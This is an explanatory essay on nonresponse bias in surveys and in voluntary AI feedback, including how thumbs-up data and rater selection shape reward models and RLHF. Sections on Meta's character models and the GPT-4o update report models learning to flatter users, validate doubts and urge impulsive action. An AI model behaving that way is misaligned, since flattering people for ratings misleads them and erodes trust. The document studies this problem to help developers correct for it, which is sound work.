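The figure of $6,766 has a standard error of $1,900, but the pattern is plausible. Well-paid people may value their time more, and people less attached to the labor market may be harder to reach. The second explanation is less certain than the first, because the model assumes that people decide as soon as they see the request. It therefore counts someone who read the first invitation but put it off until the reminder came as someone who hadn't seen it.

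The difference matters for any method that uses reluctant people to learn about silent ones. For earnings in Norway, a correction based on late responders, like the one by Harris and colleagues, would have moved the estimate in the right direction, while one based on people recruited with money would have moved it in the wrong direction.

Dutz and colleagues then built a model with both dimensions. To get useful answers from it, they had to assume that how soon people see an invitation is unrelated to how willing they are to answer. They also assumed that 40% of people never saw one, a figure chosen with advice from Statistics Norway's survey staff. Setting it at 32% or 48% gave largely similar results. Finally, they assumed that the two dimensions have separate, additive effects on outcomes. They took earnings and employment to be higher among people who are more reluctant to answer, and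 lower among people who see the invitation later.

With those assumptions, the model's ranges contained the true value for five of the six outcomes, whereas the ranges from the comparable model with a single scale contained none of them. When the researchers also assumed that outcomes change at a constant rate with reluctance, the ranges became much narrower. The model then estimated that 16.5% of people had large earnings losses, and the true figure was 16.2%. Its range for average earnings after the lockdown was $2,342 to $3,546, and the true average was $2,981.

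Earnings before the lockdown came out less well:

| Method | Estimated monthly earnings |
|---|---|
| Official records | $3,096 |
| Simple average of participants | $3,795 |
| Model with a single scale of willingness | $5,813 to $8,463 |
| Model with two dimensions and a constant rate | $4,171 to $4,376 |

The new model is far better than the old one on this outcome, but it is still further from the truth than the uncorrected average. Dutz and colleagues also designed it after seeing how other models had failed when checked against the same records. Its success on the other outcomes is therefore promising, but a test on a new survey would be more convincing.

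Political opinions can show a similar pattern. Wing (2019), in *What Can Instrumental Variables Tell Us About Nonresponse In Household Surveys*, used data from the 2011 Swiss Electoral Study, which also assigned incentives at random. The incentives raised the response rate, and the people they brought in held more nationalist views than those who would have answered anyway. Weighting the sample to match the population's recorded traits did not account for the difference. The result shows that the mix of opinions in a sample can depend on the incentive, but not which mix is closest to the country's, because there were no official records of nationalism to compare with.

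### When people skip one question

People who agree to a survey can still decline to answer parts of it, much as a regular rater giving AI feedback might click "skip" on one comparison. Researchers know much more about such people than about those who never replied, including their answers to other questions.

Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, studied people who said "don't know" when the 1992 American National Election Study asked whether the federal government should see to it that Black and white children go to the same schools. He suspected that some opponents of integration gave this answer to avoid expressing an opinion the interviewer might find offensive.

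Berinsky fitted a model in two parts, one for whether a person gives an opinion and one for what that opinion is. The model also estimates whether the influences left out of each part are correlated. He found a positive correlation, meaning that people who were more willing to answer than their recorded traits predicted also tended to support integration more than those traits predicted. By his estimates, people who said "don't know" were more likely to oppose government efforts at integration than similar people who answered, so the poll overstated public support.

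How much this matters depends on how many people abstain. If a third of people say "don't know" and support among them is 15 points lower than among those who answer, the poll overstates support by 5 points. That error could easily make a minority look like a majority on a closely divided question.

The estimate relies on assumptions about people whose opinions nobody observed. The model assumes the omitted influences follow a joint bell curve, and each part must include the right predictors. As Molenberghs and colleagues showed, another model could fit the same interviews equally well while treating the abstentions as harmless. The Norwegian study gives reason to take this problem seriously, because a model of the same family estimated pre-lockdown employment at 83% when the true figure was 57%.

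Berinsky therefore looked for a case with an official count. In the 1989 election for mayor of New York, David Dinkins, who was Black, beat Rudolph Giuliani, who is white, by fewer than three percentage points after pre-election polls showed him much further ahead. When Berinsky applied the same kind of correction to people who gave the pollsters no preference, his forecast was closer to the result. This supports his account, although voters who lied to pollsters or changed their minds would also have made the polls too favorable to Dinkins.

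Berinsky's *Silent Voices* (2004) extended the argument to social welfare and war. He found that people abstain on welfare questions for a different reason. Poorer people, who are more likely to benefit from government programs, often find it harder to turn their interests into an answer. Their "don't knows" therefore tend to hide support for welfare spending, whereas "don't knows" about integration hide opposition to a liberal policy. An AI company that interpreted every "I don't know" the same way would misread at least one of these cases.

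### Refusing the question itself

To estimate what a wetland is worth to the public, environmental economists may ask households how much they would pay to restore it, a method called contingent valuation. Some people object to the question. They refuse to name a price, or say zero, because they think that whoever drained the wetland should pay, or that putting a price on nature is wrong. Economists call these protest responses. They usually ask people for their reasons, then exclude the protest responses from the average but keep the zeros from people who say the wetland is worth nothing to them.

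Suppose 1,000 households take part. Of these, 600 name an average of $20, 200 say the wetland has no value to them, and 200 protest. Excluding the protesters gives an average of $15 per household, and counting them as zeros gives $12. If the protesters would actually value the restoration at $40 each, the average over all 1,000 households is $20.

So excluding protesters, like dropping silent users from a feedback log, relies on an assumption, in this case that they value the wetland as much, on average, as everyone else. Counting a protester as a zero is hard to defend when she has just explained that the wetland is too important to price, but excluding her may also understate how much she values it. Exclusion also removes a judgment that a government might want to hear, that it is asking the wrong people to pay.

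Sorting protests from genuine zeros takes judgment too. "I can't afford it" is a fairly clear reason for paying nothing, but "I already pay enough tax" could be an objection to the method of payment or a polite way of saying that the wetland isn't worth more money. Two researchers who classify these answers differently would get different values from the same interviews.

An AI company could face the same problem. If a rater refuses to compare two versions of a condolence letter because she thinks no machine should write one, a reward model trained on the remaining comparisons reflects only the preferences of raters who accept machine-written condolence letters. Comparing two letters gives her no way to record her objection to the assistant writing one at all.

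### From surveys to AI feedback

Survey agencies usually begin with a list of the people they want to learn about. Statistics Norway could draw its sample from the whole adult population, so it knew exactly who was missing. A chatbot company knows which of its users received a request, but those users may differ from the wider public affected by its product.

Questions also differ in whether their answers change over time. A person's earnings in February are the same whether she reports them in April or May, and Dutz and colleagues' use of the reminder depended on this. They caution that the assumption is less attractive for attitudes that can change. A user's rating of a chatbot's reply can change within hours, for example if she runs the suggested code and it fails. A late rating may therefore differ from an early one because the person has learned something, even if late raters are otherwise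 just like early ones.

When an AI system asks users to rate its replies, a bad reply can drive away the person who would have rated it. Someone's salary may also affect whether she has time for a survey, but the survey did not create her salary. The relationship between answers and silence may therefore be stronger in AI feedback than surveys suggest, although surveys alone can't establish this.

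AI systems have the advantage of asking the same people repeatedly, as panel surveys do. The National Research Council notes that researchers know a good deal about people who drop out of a panel after the first round, because they can compare their earlier answers with those of people who stay. A company can do the same with a programmer who rated fifty replies and then stopped. If her last ten ratings were all negative, her silence probably means something different from that of a colleague who was happy until he changed jobs. Researchers can learn much less about people who refused the first round, and a company can learn just as little from its feedback log about users who have never given feedback.

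An assistant can also wear people out by asking too often, which a survey that asks once cannot do. The National Research Council cites evidence from two national household surveys that, for some variables, data quality tended to be lower among people who were less likely to respond. If an assistant presses a reluctant programmer for one more rating, the programmer may click carelessly.

The test based on random incentives carries over most directly. A company could show its feedback buttons more prominently to one random set of users and offer a small reward to another. If the share of positive ratings then differs between these groups, nonresponse is distorting the ratings in at least one group, provided that neither the prominence nor the reward changes what people say. The company should vary the two separately, since in Norway more notice and more money brought in people on opposite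 sides of the average. Equal shares would not prove that the ratings are unbiased, because users who ignore every button and reward could still hold a different opinion.

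## Whose values does a model learn when feedback is voluntary?

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to measure satisfaction. If people who rate replies want different things from people who don't, the trained model will suit the raters better, even though both groups will use it.

### Who gives feedback

Published figures mostly show how many ratings arrive, which depends heavily on how the developer asks. The Google developers whom Nam and colleagues studied could ignore the feedback buttons, and they rated something in about 2% of their conversations. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked eleven people testing an AI agent for genetic analysis to submit feedback after each completed analysis. The testers submitted 96 ratings over 111 conversations (86%), and the response rate per analysis may be higher because one analysis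 could take several conversations. But these eleven had agreed to join a trial, so some self-selection may have happened before the first conversation.

Neither Nam and colleagues nor *Who's in Charge?* compares the satisfaction of people who gave ratings with that of people who didn't. The Google figures allow a rough comparison between rated and unrated turns. Developers rated about 200 turns by clicking a button, and after 32 of those (16%) they also wrote a message that the automatic classifier labeled positive or negative. Only about 8% of all turns drew such a message, so developers seem to have clicked more often when they felt strongly. The figures don't show whether pleased or annoyed developers were more likely to click.

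Users' written feedback is mostly negative. In the Google study, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in public chatbot logs, users' later messages often contain negative feedback but rarely positive feedback. Positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which attributes this to satisfied users ending the conversation. A developer who trains on written reactions will therefore learn a lot about what annoys people and little about what pleases them, while training on feedback buttons can have the opposite problem.

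### What Meta found in its feedback data

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained a model to play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. Meta's engineers also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. For most of these models, the training label was 1 if the user took the action and 0 if not. A reply without a thumbs-up therefore got a 0 whether the user disliked it or never thought about rating it.

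One result was a bias against clarifying questions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early question but reacted to the concrete answer that followed. Suppose a user asks for help with a birthday party, and the chatbot asks how many guests are coming. The user answers, gets a good plan and clicks thumbs-up on it. The question made the plan possible, but it is labeled 0 because it got no thumbs-up. A model trained to earn clicks would learn to skip the question and write a long plan for a guessed number of guests.

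Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when messages such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They may have been rating the whole conversation, but the click was attached to the last reply, so the prediction models learned to favor flattery and pleasant farewells.

The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can then predict ratings fairly well by recognizing the type of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. Predicting higher ratings for some types of conversation does no direct harm if the increase depends only on the user's request, because it raises the reward of every possible reply equally. It becomes a problem when a reply can change the type of conversation, for instance by steering an ordinary chat toward romance. The prediction models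 also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of these biases, so it is unclear which matters most.

Meta cites the failure of version 12 of the model, released in November 2024, as one reason for its present caution. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test with randomly assigned users, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to overfitting to the reward model for user conversations, which led version 12 to produce replies that this reward model scored unreliably. They connect the failure to user signals only in passing, so it is not a clean test of training on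 thumbs-ups.

Meta now uses these signals only to help choose training examples. Its engineers generate several replies to a user's message, rank them with the reward model, and use the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation as additional scores. The best replies become examples for the next version to imitate. This limits the signals' influence, because they can only help select among replies that existing models produce.

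Meta also aims to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%. The evidence for that limit is weak, since version 14 reached 68.1% on user conversations and still raised user engagement substantially. Disagreement between the two reward models looks like a better warning sign. Version 12 was the only release for which the internal model's preference fell well below 50%.

### The GPT-4o update

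OpenAI put thumbs-up and thumbs-down data directly into a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the update, which the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

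OpenAI's update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Its post reports no test of the same update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

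Feedback also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a bias in who clicks, or in what people enjoy, could affect both the training and the test of whether it had worked. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched the update based on the users' response. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week as the longer account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

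### Selection or honest liking?

Neither post discusses which users clicked, and a sycophantic model doesn't show that the raters were unrepresentative, because many people may like flattery. Suppose a chatbot writes a flattering review and a candid review of a user's short story. If 60% of users prefer the flattering one and everyone is equally likely to answer, the learned reward is 0.405 higher for the flattering review. The gap is the same if users are evenly split but those who prefer flattery are 1.5 times as likely to answer. Getting answers from everyone would remove the bias only in the second case. In the first, the developer would have to ask a different question, such as whether the review helped the user improve the story.

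There is good evidence that ratings depend partly on whether people like what a reply says. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest that a rater may favor such a reply because it sounds supportive or because she shares the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, so they conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. They don't test this, but chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button are usually rating replies to their own messages.

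*Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, using a classifier to flag those that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Users rated flagged conversations positively more often than average. Positive ratings were also more common than average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but less common where they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways they often regretted. This fits the idea that people sincerely like some replies that are bad for them, at least until they notice the harm.

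Selection could still explain part of the result. If people who are upset about a personal problem rarely complain about a poor reply, conversations about personal problems will have a high share of positive ratings even when satisfaction is only average. Training on human feedback also does not always reproduce the bias in the ratings. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the share of such replies neither rose nor fell much.

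### How training amplifies a small bias

A bias in a reward model may look modest and still have a large effect on the trained model's replies. In standard RLHF, the developer maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. For two replies A and B to the same prompt, the ideal result of that training is

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

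If people who prefer A respond with propensity a and people who prefer B respond with propensity b, selection bias adds log(a / b) to the reward gap, which is A's reward minus B's. This multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than B by (a / b) to the power 1/β, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a two-to-one difference in propensity changes the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

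In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A, but those who prefer B are twice as likely to answer. The true gap is +0.405 and the learned gap is −0.288. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either reply, training gives these odds:

| β | With the true gap | With the learned gap | Factor due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 for A | 1.3 to 1 for B | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 for A | 1.8 to 1 for B | 4 |
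| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 for A | 4.2 to 1 for B | 32 |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 for A | 18 to 1 for B | 1,024 |

At β = 1, the trained model gives the two replies in proportion to their votes. At β = 0.1, a model trained on everyone's preferences would almost always give the reply that 60% of people prefer, while a model trained on only the votes cast would give B about 95% of the time. The lower β amplifies the majority whether or not the votes represent everyone, but who votes determines which reply has that majority.

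These are the odds at the ideal optimum. Real training may stop well before that point, and β = 0.1 means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. The starting model matters too. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a model agrees with a user's mistake is

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of agreeing replies before training. The terms m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward / β) over agreeing and correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake has a tiny p(1 − p), which usually keeps the change small. For instance, 18-to-1 amplification in favor of agreement would raise its share from 50% to 95%, from 1% to 15%, and from 0.01% to about 0.2%.

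Some developers use a reward model without further training, by generating N replies and showing the user the one that scores highest. If every reply of type B scores even slightly above every reply of type A, the user gets type B whenever at least one appears. If the two types are equally common and N = 4, that happens 94% of the time. Once a bias has reversed the ranking, its size therefore hardly matters.

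Shapira and colleagues tested whether a bias in rewards predicts behavior. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of N replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew, and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment supports the claim that optimizing for reward amplifies the bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from what raters liked or from which raters answered.

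### Paid raters

Paying people for each comparison should produce far fewer silences than an optional feedback button, but raters may still be able to decline a task or quit. Suppose a company wants comparisons of replies to people in a suicidal crisis, and 30 of its 100 raters have been through such a crisis themselves. Of those 30, 80% prefer a direct reply to a gentle one, compared with 40% of the others, so 52% of all raters prefer the direct reply. If 70% of the raters with experience decline the task because it is too distressing, and 20% of the others decline, the direct reply gets only about 46% of the votes. It loses its majority because most of the raters who know the subject best didn't vote.

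Real raters with such experience might instead be more willing to take the task, which would shift the result the other way. A company could check by recording who gets each kind of task, who declines it and who later leaves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that public sources typically don't report how companies assign tasks or what raters have previously seen.

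Developers can also lose views after the raters have answered. For images that the chatbot sends without being asked, Meta had several people review each example and kept only those with strong agreement on whether an image was appropriate at that moment. This removes mistakes, but also cases on which people honestly disagree. Suppose three independent raters judge each pair of replies and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. If 60% of people prefer A, all three choose A with probability 0.216 and B with probability 0.064. Only 28% of such pairs survive, and A wins 77% of those. In general, this filter triples the learned reward gap, because both probabilities are cubed. It exaggerates every majority even though everyone answered. (Removing inconsistent raters is a different kind of filter, which acts on people instead of items.)

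Nie and colleagues tested whether reward models learn better from unanimous verdicts, using comparisons of how engaging replies were. They trained one model only on unanimous verdicts and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On pairs where all raters agreed, both were right about 71% of the time. On unfiltered pairs, the model trained on unanimous verdicts was right 59.0% of the time, no better than before training, and the other was right 60.2% of the time. The differences are small, but filtering for agreement discarded some raters' views without any clear benefit.

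Strain on raters could also bias their feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful or distressing work gradually changes what raters prefer, a process they call rater state shift. They hypothesize that strained raters come to favor replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and delay practical advice. This differs from selection because the same person keeps answering but judges differently. However, selection could hide the shift if the most strained raters quit.

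Even a small shift in judgments could matter after training. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%. The learned reward gap is 0.12, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the validating reply by 3.3. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited.

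Their paper sets out five predictions and a plan for an audit. One prediction is that raters' preference for validation grows with their total exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records on individual raters can test this. The audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and refusal. It measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern should be strong on the distressing prompts and weak on the neutral ones, whereas general training for warmth should affect replies to all the prompts about equally.

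The planned pilot compares three training stages of one openly available model. It can show whether the measurements work, but not whether strained raters caused any pattern it finds. For part of the model's training, the preference ratings came from GPT-4o rather than human raters, so the model could also have picked up a style from GPT-4o.

### Users who leave

A dissatisfied user who gives up on a chatbot also stops rating it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that only 10% of first-time users who ran into an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt succeeded. At those rates, if one first-time user in ten runs into an error, that group makes up only about 2% of the users who return. In the Google study, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were somewhat less likely to use the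 assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, but the study excluded anyone who made ten or fewer requests over the full nine weeks, so it probably missed many who gave up quickly. Both results are observational, and people also leave because they have finished a project or changed jobs.

A chatbot's satisfaction rate can rise because dissatisfied users leave, even if nobody has become happier with it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and each month 5% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied ones leave. After six months, about 441 satisfied and 47 dissatisfied users remain, so the satisfaction rate has risen from 60% to 90%. This happens even if every remaining user answers every request for feedback. If the developer then trains the model on the remaining users' ratings, the model will suit them better but may suit people like those who left even less. If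 more of those people leave, the next round of ratings will represent them even less. Neither study followed users through retraining, so the strength of this loop in practice is unknown.

Some measures of success can improve when users leave. Meta's figure for engagement depth averages only over people who used the chatbot during the test. If half of the users send 20 messages each and the other half send two, the average is 11. If a new version drives away everyone in the second group, the average rises to 20, although nobody is chatting more. Meta also reports engagement breadth, which includes people who stop, and that figure would fall by half.

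The mix of raters can also change because a model gets better. *Who's in Charge?* found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible explanation is that the models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer users had reason to complain about them and other kinds of conversation made up more of the ratings. The researchers could not separate this from real changes in how people used Claude.

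OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with replies that please people now and disappoint them later. But a company that measures satisfaction only among long-term users will miss everyone who left, unless it counts departures or asks a sample of former users why they stopped.

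## Can missing answers be corrected for?

A developer cannot tell what silent users thought from a log of ratings alone. To correct for the missing answers, she needs either new data or an assumption about the people who did not answer. If she assumes less, she has to accept a wider range of possible results.

The earlier thumbs example is a good test because we know that 70% of its 10,000 replies are good. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%, so the log contains 70 thumbs-up, 120 thumbs-down and 9,810 silences. Only 36.8% of the ratings are positive.

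### Bounds without assumptions

The true share of good replies is a weighted average:

P(good) = P(good | rated) × P(rated) + P(good | silent) × P(silent)

The log supplies every term except P(good | silent). Setting that term to 0 and then to 1 gives the range mentioned earlier, from 0.7% to 98.8%. The width of this range equals the share of missing answers, here 98.1%, however large the log is.

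According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski later built a large body of work on them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with them because they are as credible as an inference can be. Assuming that data are missing at random gives a single number instead, but may make the inference much less credible.

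*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the bounds to a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024. About 1.4% of the voters callers tried to reach took part. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If nothing is assumed about the voters who did not take part, the best estimate is 50.1%, and the total margin of error, which allows for the worst possible bias, is 49.3 points. Weighting respondents by age or sex would not help, because the nonrespondents in each group could still prefer either candidate.

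The bounds become narrower if some answers are missing for reasons unrelated to what those answers would have been. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) estimates how common HIV is in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection. The researchers assume that this carelessness was unrelated to anyone's HIV status. A chatbot developer could do the same if her software recorded who saw the feedback buttons. Suppose a fault unrelated to the quality of the replies hid the buttons from 9,000 of the 9,810 silent users. She could exclude those 9,000 and calculate the bounds from the remaining 1,000 users, which gives 7% to 88%.

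### Following up a sample of the silent

Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a more direct solution in 1946, for surveys by mail. Researchers take a random sample of the people who did not return the questionnaire and interview them. They then combine the two groups in proportion to their size:

estimate = (share who answered at first) × (their average) + (share who did not) × (average in the follow-up)

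In the thumbs example, 6,930 of the 9,810 silent users (70.6%) were satisfied. If all the silent users answered a follow-up, the estimate for all users would be 0.019 × 36.8% + 0.981 × 70.6% = 70%. If a random sample of 200 silent users were asked instead and everyone replied, the margin of error would be about 6 points, whereas the 190 voluntary ratings are 33 points off.

The method needs no assumption about why people were silent, but it does need them to answer the second time. Suppose the developer contacts 200 silent users and 120 reply, 85 of them positively. If the other 80 were all dissatisfied, 42.5% of the 200 would be satisfied, and if they were all satisfied, 82.5% would be. The share of all users who are satisfied would then be between about 42% and 82%, or roughly 36% and 87% after allowing for sampling error. If she assumes that the 80 are like the 120, she gets 70%, which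 is right in this example, but she is again assuming that silence is unrelated to satisfaction.

Even so, contacting 200 people has narrowed the bounds from 98 points wide to 39. The remaining width is the silent share multiplied by the share of the follow-up sample that stays silent, so it is better to pursue a small sample persistently than to send everyone another reminder. The follow-up also has to measure the same thing as the original request, but a user who hears from the developer a week later may have forgotten the reply or changed her mind about it.

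### Weighting

If a person had one chance in 50 of answering, her answer can stand for 50 people like her. Inverse-propensity weighting applies this idea to every answer:

estimate = (1 / N) × sum over the answers of y / π

Here N is the number of requests, y is the answer and π is the propensity to give it. With the true propensities, the method is exact. The 70 thumbs-up represent 70 / 0.01 = 7,000 replies and the 120 thumbs-down represent 120 / 0.04 = 3,000.

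The developer doesn't know these propensities, because they depend on whether silent users were satisfied. She can only estimate them from what the log records, such as the topic. Suppose the 10,000 replies divide into two topics, and in both topics satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%.

| Topic | Replies | Truly good | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
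| Coding | 4,000 | 40% | 16 | 96 | 2.8% |
| Cooking | 6,000 | 90% | 54 | 24 | 1.3% |

Weighting by topic gives (16 / 0.028 + 54 / 0.013) / 10,000, or 47.3%. This is better than the raw figure of 36.8%, which coding influenced too much. It is still 23 points too low because dissatisfied users are also more likely to rate within each topic.

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, m(x), which predicts the answer from the recorded features x:

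estimate = average over all requests of [ m(x) + (y − m(x)) / π(x) if answered, or m(x) if not ]

The correction terms average out to zero if the predictions are right, and they cancel the errors in the predictions if the propensities are right. The estimate is therefore reliable when either model is correct, provided answers are missing at random given x. That condition fails in the example, and the method gives 47.3% again because both models use only the topic.

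Developers can train a reward model with the same weights by multiplying each comparison's term in the objective by 1/π. Very small propensities make this unstable. If π is 0.001, a single careless click is weighted as if 1,000 people had made it.

### Instruments and selection models

An instrument is something that changes whether people answer but not what they would say, such as a randomly assigned reward or reminder. Suppose the developer takes another 10,000 replies at random, again with 7,000 good ones, and shows a large rating prompt under each. Satisfied users rate 20% of the time and dissatisfied users 40%, which produces 1,400 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down. The positive share is 53.8%, against 36.8% without the prompt, so response must be related to satisfaction. The bounds for the prompted group are 14% and 88%. The true share is the same in both groups, so it has to lie within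 both sets of bounds. In this example, that leaves the range at 14% to 88%, because the prompted group's bounds fall inside the other group's.

To get a single number, she has to extrapolate from people who answered unprompted, and people who needed the prompt, to people who never answered. Heckman's selection model, from 1979, does this with the same two parts as Berinsky's model of "don't know" answers, one for the opinion and one for the decision to answer. In the version for yes-or-no opinions that Harris and colleagues use,

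the user is satisfied if β + ε ≥ 0

the user answers if α + u ≥ 0

The number β sets the overall level of satisfaction, and α sets how readily people answer, so the prompt raises α but doesn't change β. The terms ε and u stand for everything else that differs between people, and are again assumed to follow a joint bell curve. If their correlation, ρ, is negative, people who are more willing to answer tend to be less satisfied.

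Fitting this model to the two groups gives a ρ of about −0.35 and an overall satisfaction rate of about 70%. That is almost exactly right, but only because the invented users happen to fit the bell curve. The counts would have been the same if all 7,400 silent users in the prompted group had been dissatisfied, which would mean that only 14% of the replies were good. Only the assumption of a bell curve rules this out. The Norwegian survey showed that such an extrapolation can fail badly with real people.

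The method also needs an instrument that has a real effect on whether people respond. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) surveyed academic researchers and found that random incentives and reminders both changed response significantly, so Heckman's correction was feasible. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) used a survey that had randomized an advance postcard, the order of the questions, the study's title and whether a cash incentive was visible. These features were too weakly related to response to be useful instruments (p = 0.418), so the paper relied on records of repeated contact attempts instead.

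Harris and colleagues also avoid the need for random incentives. They send everyone the same series of reminders and estimate ρ from the difference between early and late responders. This works only if opinions stay the same between reminders. They give the example of a survey during a pandemic. The method would do badly if the survey asked whether people were currently ill, and better if it asked whether they had been ill on a particular date. They also warn that many reminders in quick succession could annoy people into giving answers unrelated to the truth.

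With three or more requests, researchers can partly check the model. Harris and colleagues estimate ρ from the first two requests and test whether it predicts the replies to later ones. In their student survey, the later replies fit the prediction (p = 0.950). This supports the extrapolation from early to late responders, but the 84% of students who never replied might not follow the same trend.

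### Sensitivity analysis

A developer who cannot estimate how satisfaction affects response can instead calculate the result for a range of possibilities. Let κ be how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate as satisfied ones. Then

true odds of a good reply = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

| κ | Share of good replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 1.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 53.8% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 10 | 85.4% |

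This often makes the disagreement easier to manage. To decide whether most replies are good, the developer only has to judge whether κ is above 1.7. When comparing two replies, she can similarly subtract a range of values for log(a / b) from the learned reward gap, where a and b are the propensities of A's and B's supporters to answer. In the earlier example, with 18 votes for A and 24 for B, the gap is −0.29 if both sides are equally willing to answer and +0.41 if B's supporters are twice as willing. If she considers both plausible, she cannot tell from the votes which reply people prefer.

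Dominitz and Manski similarly limit how far the poll's nonrespondents may differ from its respondents. If Biden was behind and his supporters were reluctant to take part, support for Trump might be up to 10 points lower among nonrespondents. The estimate for Trump then falls from 54.4% to 49.5%, with a total margin of error of 5.1 points, so his lead disappears.

The result is reliable only if the assumed limits are right. Suppose the chatbot developer assumes that satisfaction among silent users is within 10 points of the 36.8% among raters. She then gets a range of 27% to 47%, which is reassuringly narrow but doesn't include the true satisfaction rate.

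### Using a language model's assessment

A chatbot company usually has the whole conversation even when the user leaves no rating. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) use a language model to assess each conversation, for example by judging whether it solved the user's problem. They assume that among users with the same true opinion and the same recorded features, the assessment is unrelated to whether the user leaves a rating. They do not assume that the assessments are accurate.

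Suppose the model marks 80% of good replies and 30% of bad ones as successful. The thumbs example would then produce these counts:

| | Marked successful | Marked unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 56 | 14 |
| Thumbs-down | 36 | 84 |
| Silence | 6,408 | 3,402 |

Let g be the number of silent satisfied users for each thumbs-up, and b the number of silent dissatisfied users for each thumbs-down. By assumption, silent users have the same mix of assessments as raters with the same opinion, so

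56g + 36b = 6,408

14g + 84b = 3,402

The solution is g = 99 and b = 24, so there are 70 × 99 = 6,930 silent satisfied users, and 70% of all users are satisfied. The method recovers the true share even though the language model often makes mistakes. With only 190 real ratings, however, sampling error would make the estimate much less precise.

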